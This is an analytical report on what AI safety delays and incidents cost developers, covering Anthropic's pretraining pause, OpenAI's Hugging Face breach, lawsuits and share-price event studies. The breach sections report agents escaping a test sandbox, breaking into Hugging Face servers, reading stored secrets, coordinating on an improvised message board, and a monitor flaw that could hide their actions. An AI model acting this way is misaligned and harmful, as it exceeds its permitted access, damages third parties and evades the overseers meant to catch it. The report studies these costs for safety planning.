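A recent decision by Anthropic shows how hard it is to price time. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident lay behind the decision. (Two months earlier, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some later-stage training after a series of misalignment incidents.)

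The six weeks are a prevention cost, not an evaluation cost, because Anthropic used them to improve its safeguards. But a developer that held back a model for six weeks of testing would have the same problem pricing the delay. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also writes in his essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no amount.

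If the next model would have added 10% to revenue and reaches customers six weeks late, the formula gives a loss of about $235 million, not counting any lasting losses. The release may not slip by that much, however. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. One likely reason is that Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can use what it has learned in the meantime when pretraining begins.

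Amodei compares six calendar weeks with the gap between competitors, while Lifland estimates when AI will reach certain abilities. Neither gives a figure for lost sales. If the new model's release slipped by only three days, the same formula would put the loss at about $17 million, so the commercial cost could be less than a tenth of an estimate based on the length of the delay.

A shorter wait could slow a developer more if it applies to the developer's own use of the model. Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that applying this rule throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These forecasts are very uncertain, but the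 same reasoning applies to testing. A test that keeps a model from the developer's own researchers may set the developer back more than one that keeps it from customers for the same number of days, because the researchers would have used the model to build the next one.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The company loses the work they would otherwise have done. That loss won't show up as delay, or as a new expense in an ordinary budget, because the researchers' salaries stay the same.

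Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The rise doesn't show that the delay was free or that it made the company more valuable. The price had been below $83 the week before, and the same essay included Amodei's proposals for regulating the whole industry, which alone could have moved the shares. Even a $235 million loss would be far too small to detect in the daily share price movements of a company that investors had valued at more than $1 trillion.

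## What have AI incidents cost so far?

OpenAI also held back some of its training in 2026, partly because of an incident that July. While the company was testing its models' hacking ability, several of them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented AI incident, but the published accounts do not include its total cost.

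*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents, which are models working on their own over many steps, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including the credentials for a monitoring tool. METR's investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved. A larger intrusion takes more work to investigate and exposes more credentials that need replacing. If replacing each of the 956 secrets took two hours at $150 an hour, both invented figures, the replacements alone would cost about $290,000.

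### The ledger for the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI described most of its own costs in two 2026 posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August). The posts give durations and proportions but no amounts of money. In the table below, "known" means the figure is public, "estimable" means enough is public for a rough calculation, and "unknown" means any figure would be a guess.

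| Cost | What is public | Amount in money |
|---|---|---|
| Halted research workloads | Some had still not resumed on 26 August | Unknown |
| Reinforcement learning on models planned for release | Paused for two weeks | Estimable |
| Largest planned training run | Still on hold on 26 August | Unknown |
| New monitoring | Adds about 20% to the computing it covers | Estimable |
| Withdrawn research model | Similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol; never intended for release | Unknown |
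| Investigations | One security firm, two research organisations and OpenAI's own staff | Estimable |
| Compensation for Hugging Face | Request for $100 million of computing | Request known, payment unknown |
| Hugging Face's own response | Containment and investigation | Unknown |
| Lost data or service for OpenAI's customers | None | Known: zero |

Right after the incident, OpenAI halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the halted workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". An outsider can't calculate the dollar cost without knowing how many workloads stopped, for how long, and what the company would have learned from them.

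The cost of the two-week pause is easier to estimate. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development over four months, or about $570 million every two weeks. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the paused training made up a tenth of that spending and that the machines stood idle, OpenAI would have wasted about $57 million. The real figure would be lower if OpenAI used the machines for other work, and higher if its spending has grown since 2025.

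The cost-of-delay formula gives another estimate of the same loss. If the pause delayed by two weeks a model that would have brought in an extra $100 million a week, OpenAI lost $60 million of profit at a 30% margin. Adding this to the $57 million would count the same loss twice. OpenAI pays for the machines whether or not they are busy, so its extra loss is either the profit lost to the delay or the price of more computing to catch up.

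The hold on the largest run is harder to price because its length is unclear. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that this training resumed on 1 October, but does not specify whether that included the run on hold since August. If it did, the hold lasted at least six weeks.

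The breach may explain only some of those weeks, because OpenAI also cited early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability as a reason for slowing down. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the company would have needed tighter controls for that model even without the breach. If, for example, the hold lasted six weeks and Astra alone would have justified four, the breach would account for two, and an analyst who attributed all six to it would triple its estimated cost.

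### Monitoring and repairs

Monitoring could be the most expensive item on the list. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it also requires monitoring of every other use of the model with tools. Detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

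Every $100 million of monitored computing therefore costs about $20 million more. If the rule covered a hypothetical $3 billion of computing a year, monitoring would cost $600 million a year, or 120 times as much as a $5 million level 3 audit. The breach may account for only part of this cost. If OpenAI would have introduced the same monitoring for Astra three months later anyway, the breach added only three months of spending, or $150 million. The monitoring also protects against future incidents, so its cost counts as appraisal.

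METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, BNN Bloomberg reports. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also moved staff onto security and alignment, and rebuilt the environments in which it trains and tests models. After the September incident, it had teams of agents try to break out of these environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose developers have since released updated versions. This benefits many companies that had nothing to do with the breach. An estimate of the net cost to society would subtract that benefit from the cost of the repairs, but an estimate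 of OpenAI's own costs would leave it out.

In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven most of the attack, and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI loses whatever its researchers would have learned from the model. It loses no sales, because it never planned to release the model, and it had already spent the money to train it.

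### Investigations and compensation

OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, while METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the models' behaviour. The accounts of this work don't include any fees. As an illustration with invented inputs, ten outside specialists working full time at $400 an hour for the five weeks between OpenAI's first disclosure and its technical report would have cost $800,000. The actual bill would have to be many times larger to be significant compared with the cost of the pause in training.

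OpenAI's wider review of its agents' activity was still going on in October. By then, it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg. Each organisation then has to check its own systems. If 100 of them spent $10,000 each on this, the total would be $1 million, none of which would appear in OpenAI's accounts unless it reimbursed them.

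Hugging Face also had to respond before it knew who was responsible. Its security team stopped the intrusion and began reconstructing it using the company's own open-source models. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face initially bore the cost of this work, whatever it might recover later.

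On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing to help build defences against cyberattacks, and for details of the hack that others could study (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Two days later, OpenAI had agreed to neither request (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Delangue told CNN on 31 July that the two companies were having "good conversations", but Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought it unclear whether OpenAI would ever provide the computing. OpenAI did give Hugging Face access to a programme that lets selected defenders use its models for security work, and in August it published a technical report on the breach.

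Delangue wanted the $100 million of computing to help the wider Hugging Face community defend itself. He did not present the figure as the company's total losses, and it should not be counted that way. The gift could also cost OpenAI less than $100 million. If OpenAI gave use of its own models with that list price, at a 30% margin, supplying it would cost about $70 million. Novak also reads Delangue's remarks as a hint that Hugging Face is too small to sue a frontier AI company. If so, OpenAI's private cost may stay low even if the harm was considerable.

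### The warnings before the breach

Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team saw an agent gaining forbidden internet access and using an improvised message board. Constantin reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

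OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, as Constantin quotes it, uses the milder "could have". An earlier response might have prevented the breach, but only if it had dealt with the right problem. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume. The agents were back on the internet the day the rebuilding was finished. The people leading the response had not understood how the agents were communicating. Another team had seen signs of it in May, but that information hadn't reached them.

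Stopping an evaluation also costs money, and staff can't know in advance which alerts will be followed by a breach. Suppose one alert in 50 comes before a breach costing $200 million, and stopping the evaluation would prevent it. Each stop would then save $4 million on average, so stopping would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

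OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so it may do less well on an incident that looks different.

Some of the precautions were already available. OpenAI ran the test without the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. It later found that, in the same kind of evaluation, these protections can reduce how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had a reason to use fewer safeguards, since it wanted to find out the most that the models could do and restrained models might have appeared weaker than they were, but it could still have run the test behind stronger barriers.

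The choice of tasks also contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents tried increasingly risky ways to find the answers instead of giving up. Removing the 198 tasks, or limiting the time agents could spend on them, would have cost very little, but it would have made the test less useful for measuring the newest models.

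Barry argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led people to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. Earlier tests had therefore produced useful information about the danger, but OpenAI lacked the containment and monitoring to match it. More capability tests in the same environment could have made a breach more likely.

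### Lawsuits and settlements

The Hugging Face breach happened before release, and its largest costs probably came from interrupted research. When customers are harmed, more of the cost may come from lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In October 2026, Tech Policy Press reported that the company faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms and a suit by eight state attorneys general, who accuse it of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

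Until a lawsuit ends, a developer can only estimate its expected cost. In a hypothetical example, a developer faces 12 suits, each with a 20% chance of ending in a $10 million payment and each costing $2 million to defend. The expected cost is $48 million, half of which is lawyers' fees that the developer pays even if it wins every case. The real chances depend on questions that courts are still working out, such as how far a developer is responsible for what a user does after talking to a chatbot. A settlement can also commit the developer to product changes, whose cost is not included in the headline amount.

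Anthropic's copyright settlement is a much larger known cost. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to end a class action by authors. The judge had ruled that using books to train the model was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

The $1.5 billion settlement is not an argument for more safety testing, because the wrongdoing lay in how Anthropic obtained the books. Even a perfect evaluation of the finished model would not have prevented that, though a lawyer checking the source of the data might have. In the lifetime cost formula, the settlement belongs with T, the cost of training, because spending more on E would not have reduced it. A developer that counted it as an incident cost would greatly overstate what testing could save.

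At the low end of the scale, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer C$812.02, including interest and fees, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told the customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and claim the bereavement discount later, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

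The airline probably spent more than C$812 in staff time on the dispute. Air Canada, as the deployer, paid the full C$812, and the decision required nothing from the chatbot's supplier. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the case is weak evidence of how often today's frontier models make such mistakes. It does show how a company can become liable for an error that costs each customer a few hundred dollars. If a chatbot gave the same wrong answer to 10,000 people and each recovered C$650, roughly the damages in Moffatt's case, the company would owe C$6.5 million. A few test questions about the airline's refund policy might have caught the mistake.

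Professional users can also pay for AI incidents. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US federal court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases made up by ChatGPT. OpenAI did not have to pay any of the fine, so the case adds nothing to the developer's private cost.

The Anthropic settlement is more than two million times the size of the Air Canada award. An average of the two would not help a developer predict the cost of its next incident, so the lifetime cost formula keeps the types of incident separate.

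### What organisations do after an incident

Court awards are only one kind of response to AI incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, March 2026) is a broad survey of what organisations and others reportedly do when AI goes wrong. The researchers started with 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from three public collections of AI incidents. They used a language model to pick out the responses each article mentioned, and classified 6,893 of the entries.

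They began with an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, compiled at MIT, and found that it left out much of what happens after an incident. They added four categories:

- corrective and restrictive actions
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial

The full scheme has 32 subcategories. Subcategories in the four new categories made up 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the collection, and 77% to 81% of the classified entries had at least one such label. A budget based only on the original list of planned safeguards would therefore leave out costs that are common in reported incidents.

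Most incidents also involve more than one response. The researchers assigned about 24,000 labels, or roughly three and a half for each classified entry. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach would need several labels, because the company withdrew a model, tightened security, brought in outside investigators and warned other organisations. A developer that budgets only for repairing the model would leave out most of this work.

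Denial looks like the cheapest response to an AI incident at first. Popchanovska and colleagues draw on crisis communication research, which distinguishes denying responsibility from playing it down and from rebuilding trust through an apology or compensation. They argue that denial can protect a company's reputation but leaves the hazard in place, and may delay action to reduce the harm. Suppose a faulty chatbot causes $1 million of harm a month, and a company saves $500,000 by denying the fault for three months before repairing it. The delay causes $3 million of harm, but the company still saves money overall if it pays for less than a sixth of that harm.

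The study does not estimate the cost of any of these responses. It warns that it records what the media reported, and that a response may be only a promise the organisation never kept. It did not check whether the responses worked. News articles probably mention lawsuits and public apologies more often than private repairs, so the percentages are a poor guide to where the money goes. The categories are still a useful checklist for anyone adding up the costs of an incident.

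### What loss surveys claim

The accounting and consulting firm EY reported in its *Responsible AI Pulse* survey of October 2025 that 99% of organisations had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% had lost more than $1 million. It estimated the average loss at $4.4 million. The respondents were 975 senior executives in 21 countries, all at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

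These were the executives' own estimates, and the losses covered much more than incidents as this report defines them. Two of the most common risks were breaking AI regulations and falling short of sustainability goals. A company whose data centres used more electricity than planned could count as having an AI-related loss, although no test of a model's behaviour would have prevented it. EY also sells advice on managing AI risks, so it benefits if companies believe that such losses are widespread. The answers may still be accurate, but EY's interest is a reason to want the underlying records before using the $4.4 million in a calculation.

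IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) covers 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored it. The average breach cost $4.44 million. Breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations where employees made heavy use of AI tools without approval, although the difference may partly reflect weaker security in general.

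Of the 600 organisations, 13%, or about 78, reported a breach of an AI model or application. Every organisation in the sample had already had a breach of some kind, so the 13% is not the share of all companies that suffer an AI breach. A sample like this can help estimate L, the average loss per incident in the lifetime cost formula, but not n, the expected number of incidents. Multiplying $4.44 million by 13% gives about $577,000, which is therefore not any company's expected yearly loss.

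Both surveys asked organisations that mostly use AI developed by someone else, so the answers are weak evidence of a developer's own costs. The surveys were also too early to include anything like the Hugging Face breach. Much of the loss from that breach was research that OpenAI had to postpone, and companies that only use AI have no such loss to report.

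## How much does a damaged reputation cost, and can it be measured?

When a company's chatbot misbehaves in public, the most common harm is reputational damage. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 for which much of the conversation was public. It classed the main harm to the deployer as reputational in 87% of these (about 59), legal liability in about seven, and financial loss in two.

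How the cases were selected helps explain the 87%. The researchers found them in the news, on social media and in a public incident database, so every case had already attracted some attention. They acknowledge that this probably affected the result. When an incident did several kinds of harm, they counted only the "most critical business consequence". They also included cases where the harm was slight. Only about a fifth of the reputational cases had severe consequences, and in 69% of all incidents the deployer did not change the chatbot.

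In RealHarm, an incident could get the highest severity rating for negative coverage in major international media, whether or not any customers left. RealHarm therefore shows that AI failures often embarrass companies, but not how much money the companies lose as a result. Economists usually estimate that loss from share prices.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) describe the usual steps in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*. The analyst uses a period before the news to estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market and the industry, then predicts the shares' return on the day of the news from that relationship. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted return.

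Because news can leak early or take time to sink in, analysts usually add up the abnormal returns over several days. In symbols, following the approach in a finance course by Vansteenberghe (2026), *Quantitative methods in finance*:

AR_t = R_t − (a + b × M_t)

CAR = Σ_t AR_t

R is the return on the company's shares on day t, M is the market's return, and a and b describe how the shares moved with the market before the news. AR is the abnormal return, and CAR, the cumulative abnormal return, is the sum of AR over the chosen days.

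Suppose a developer worth $100 billion announces that one of its models has leaked customers' data. The developer's shares normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, so b is 1.2 and a is zero.

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the news | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.8% | −0.2% |
| Day of the news | −1.0% | −1.2% | −4.2% | −3.0% |
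| Day after the news | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.8% | +0.2% |
| Total | −1.0% | −1.2% | −4.2% | −3.0% |

The shares fell by 4.2%, but a fall in the wider market accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that. The remaining 3 percentage points are worth $3 billion. If investors expect the developer to pay $1 billion in fines, compensation and repairs, the other $2 billion is the reputational loss.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, define this loss as the present value of the future cash a company loses through lower sales and higher contracting and financing costs. The subtraction measures this loss accurately only if investors have estimated the direct costs correctly and the analyst has included all of them. For example, if the leak also forces the developer to pause training for two weeks, its shares may fall because its next model will be late. An analyst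 who doesn't subtract the cost of that delay will count it as damage to the developer's reputation.

### How far do shares fall?

Cyber incidents are the closest well-studied comparison. In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) used news headlines to identify incidents at 119 listed North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Over three days, the companies' shares fell an average of 0.89% more than predicted. The median loss was $123 million per incident.

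This result was highly significant in a standard test, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large an average fall. But Celeny and colleagues think the test wrongly assumes that share prices are no more volatile around an incident than at other times, and that each company's abnormal return is independent of the others'. Returns can move together because the companies often resemble one another and one attack can affect the whole market. When the researchers corrected for both problems, the average fall was no longer significant. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a later version of the study by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion.

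The correction leaves the best estimate at 0.89% but makes it much less certain, so the true average could be zero or well above 1%. Data breaches still stood out, costing companies an average of 1.3% of their value, or $1.9 billion, and companies in the health sector lost 5.2%. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) likewise found larger falls at companies that people expect to protect their privacy.

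A fall of 0.9% in a single company's share price is hard to distinguish from ordinary movements. Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023), in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, report that the daily return on Google's shares had a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 1.7% before a fine in March 2020. Over three days, that is about 2.9%. With that much variation, an analyst would need more than 40 independent incidents to distinguish an average fall of 0.9% from chance, although removing the market's movements reduces the variation somewhat. For a company worth $1 trillion, 2.9% is $29 billion, so an analyst could not detect a $1 billion loss from one incident in the share price.

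*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies, found that the failures reduced the companies' value. The effect was stronger for small companies and in more recent years. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found a far larger effect, an average abnormal loss of 21%. But they studied only five companies, so one or two large losses could account for most of that average, and adding a sixth company could change it a great deal. The five also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than companies without AI incidents. The incidents might have caused those problems, but companies already in trouble might also be more likely to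 have incidents, or to lose investors' confidence when they do. The 21% figure is therefore too uncertain for a developer to use as an estimate of its own costs.

Even the 0.89% is hard to apply to a frontier developer. It would mean a loss of $8.9 billion for a company worth $1 trillion, about six times Anthropic's copyright settlement. But Song and colleagues and a British study of regulatory fines both found smaller percentage losses at larger companies, and most companies in all these samples were far smaller than a leading AI developer.

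### Whether the victims were customers

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015), a British study, gives the best evidence that reputational losses can be much larger than fines. Between 2001 and early 2011, British regulators normally said nothing about an investigation until it was over, then announced the offence and the penalty together. Because lawsuits by investors were also very rare, investors learned about the misconduct and its direct cost on the same day. This makes it unusually easy to separate the reputational loss from the direct cost.

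Armour and colleagues started with 83 cases involving listed companies and excluded those where the news had leaked, the compensation was unclear or another event coincided, which left 40. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. Karpoff and colleagues found something similar among 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large.

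Armour and colleagues found that the reputational loss was unrelated to the size of the fine, so these results can't be used as multipliers. For example, a developer expecting a $10 million fine can't assume that it would also lose $90 million in reputation.

The victims' relationship with the company mattered more. Shares fell when a company had wronged its customers or investors, but did not react when it had harmed outsiders, for instance by failing to prevent money laundering. Customers have a reason to leave a bank that cheated other customers, but its carelessness about money laundering may not affect the service they get.

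Reputational damage may also depend on who is to blame. In *Measuring Reputational Risk*, Perry and de Fontnouvelle (2005) studied major losses at companies, such as those from fraud. A company's market value fell by about the amount of the loss when an outside event caused it, which implies no reputational damage, but by more than twice that amount when the company's own staff had committed fraud.

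On this evidence, OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face might have done little damage to OpenAI's reputation with investors, because the victim was another company and OpenAI's customers lost no data or service. If a model leaked the confidential files of the banks that use it, the damage could be much greater. But the comparison with British financial companies is not exact, because a bank that lets OpenAI's agents into its own systems might well care that similar agents broke into another company's.

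If markets ignore harm to outsiders, a developer's reputation gives it little financial reason to prevent that harm. Armour, Mayer and Polo draw this conclusion in a VoxEU column and argue that official penalties should be much higher when the victims are outsiders.

Some evidence also suggests that markets barely react to even large fines. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues studied 31 fines of at least €450,000 under European data protection law, including four against Meta's companies. They concluded that some repeat offenders and their shareholders had come to treat a fine as a price. The study is weak evidence about AI, however, because the researchers counted data protection offences as unethical AI practices, including a data breach for which British Airways was fined €22 million.

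These findings are compatible because investors can react strongly when a failure gives customers a reason to leave and hardly at all when it does not. The average reaction across both kinds of failure will be small and uncertain. A ledger should therefore list the reputational cost of incidents that harm customers separately from that of incidents that harm outsiders, and the figure for outsiders should be much lower, possibly zero.

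### Are AI risks priced?

Investors might also react before anything goes wrong, by paying less for shares exposed to AI risk. Those shares would then earn higher returns on average as compensation, and economists would call the risk "priced". Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested this with 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025.

Shen used software to group the articles into topics, then matched the topics to seven areas of AI risk in a list compiled at MIT. This produced a daily measure of news for four of them: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in each measure, and checked whether companies with stronger links earned different returns.

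Only misinformation was reliably priced into share returns. Shares that moved most closely with the misinformation measure earned roughly 0.5% a month more than those that moved least closely with it, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. But the measure peaked mostly on news about AI regulation, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so Shen interprets it as a measure of how clear AI policy is. Investors seem to have wanted higher returns in exchange for uncertainty about policy, and the result provides little evidence about chatbots that give false answers.

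The area closest to this report, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", received no weight in the matching, so Shen had no measure of it to test. The study therefore cannot show that investors ignore safety failures.

Even if a test found no effect on the returns investors require, an incident could still be costly for the developer. Suppose a serious incident would wipe out a tenth of one developer's value but leave other companies unharmed. Investors who own shares in hundreds of companies could mostly ignore that risk, so they would not need higher returns to accept it.

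### Google's Bard error

The most famous fall in a share price after an AI mistake came in February 2023. Google had advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with an example in which it said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. After the press reported the error, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 7.7% on 8 February, cutting its market value by roughly $100 billion. Le Jeune and colleagues list this as one of their two cases of financial loss, but say only that the error "contributed" to the fall.

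The American market also fell by about 1.1% that day. If Alphabet's shares normally moved in line with the market, the abnormal return was −6.6%, a loss of about $86 billion. The shares fell by about another 4% the next day, so a three-day window would give a larger loss.

Much of that fall may have had nothing to do with the telescope error. Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot the day before, and Google held its own AI event in Paris on the day of the fall. Investors may have worried that Google was behind in AI and would lose its lead in search. The error could have added to those worries, but an event study cannot separate the effects of news that arrives at the same time.

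Google suffered no obvious lasting damage from the error. Alphabet's shares were back above their pre-error price by mid-May, after Google presented new AI products at its annual developer conference. They finished 2023 about 30% above that price, while the S&P 500 rose about 15% over the same period.

The shares might have risen further without the error, so their recovery does not prove that it cost nothing. With a daily standard deviation of 1.7%, ordinary variation over three months is about 13%, twice the original abnormal fall. A longer window gives investors time to correct an overreaction, but it also includes so much other news that the effect of one mistake can no longer be distinguished. Research on data breaches has the same difficulty. Celeny and colleagues review an earlier study by Tosun that found a significant fall only on the day after the announcement, and another by Lending,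 Minnick and Schorno that found the companies' shares had done 3.5% worse over a year.

The $100 billion figure is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of an AI error in a TCO calculation. It also does little to justify expensive model testing, because someone checking the advertisement could have found the mistake with a quick search.

### Why frontier developers are hard to study

Most event studies leave out the leading AI developers because those companies had no publicly traded shares. OpenAI was private when its models attacked Hugging Face, so there was no share price to study. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and by early December it had about two weeks of prices. That is too few for the method used by Méndez-Suárez and colleagues, who estimated normal returns from 200 trading days ending 50 days before each fine. Google and Meta have long price histories, but they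 earn most of their money from advertising, so only a very serious AI incident would affect their share prices.

News about one AI company also moves the shares of others. In February 2026, Anthropic released a tool for legal work, and shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) reports that American companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model in January 2025. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) also reports a wider gap between the returns of more and less exposed companies around major model releases.

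The effects can be uneven. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) describes how 31 companies reacted to news about Anthropic that February, with the sharpest falls concentrated among those whose revenue faster modernisation threatened most directly. All of these examples concern new products and abilities, so they show how AI news spreads between companies but not how investors react to a safety failure. Durongkadej and colleagues found a spillover from AI incidents, but it was only 0.13% for the financial industry over three days.

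Johannesson and colleagues point out that spillovers distort the event study, because the analyst predicts a company's return from an index that the same news may have moved. Suppose a developer's shares normally move in line with an index of AI companies, and fall by 3% after an incident. If investors expect rivals to win its customers, the index might rise by 1%, and the abnormal return would be −4%. If they expect stricter rules for everyone, the index might fall by 2%, and the abnormal return would be only −1%, even though the developer's shareholders have lost the same amount.

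The second case is plausible for AI. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that, within days of the news about Hugging Face, many technology companies signed an open letter urging the American government not to ban models with freely available weights. OpenAI's incident had become a political problem for companies that had nothing to do with it. An analyst can leave the affected rivals out of the index or use the whole market instead, but the same problem remains if AI companies make up a large share of the market's value.

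A three-day window around OpenAI's first announcement would also have missed much of the news, because the full extent of the Hugging Face breach emerged over several months. Even with a share price, an analyst would not have known how much to subtract for direct costs, which were mostly unknown.

### Customers and revenue

Sales figures would be more direct evidence, because they do not depend on investors' guesses. Celeny and colleagues cite Lending, Minnick and Schorno, who found that after a data breach banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales. They also cite research by Kamiya and others that found slower sales growth or lower credit ratings.

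There is no comparable public evidence for the AI incidents of 2026. OpenAI has not published figures for customers or revenue lost because of the Hugging Face breach, and outsiders could not work them out from its total revenue. If a developer's sales would have grown by 10% in a quarter and an incident makes them 1% lower than they would have been, sales still grow by 8.9%. An outsider could easily attribute the difference to prices or a rival's new model.

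The loss could still be large compared with the cost of testing. A company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would lose $170 million in revenue if it lost 1% of its sales for one quarter. At a 30% margin, that is about $51 million in profit, or ten times the price of a $5 million audit. If the customers stayed away for a year, the lost profit would be about $204 million before discounting.

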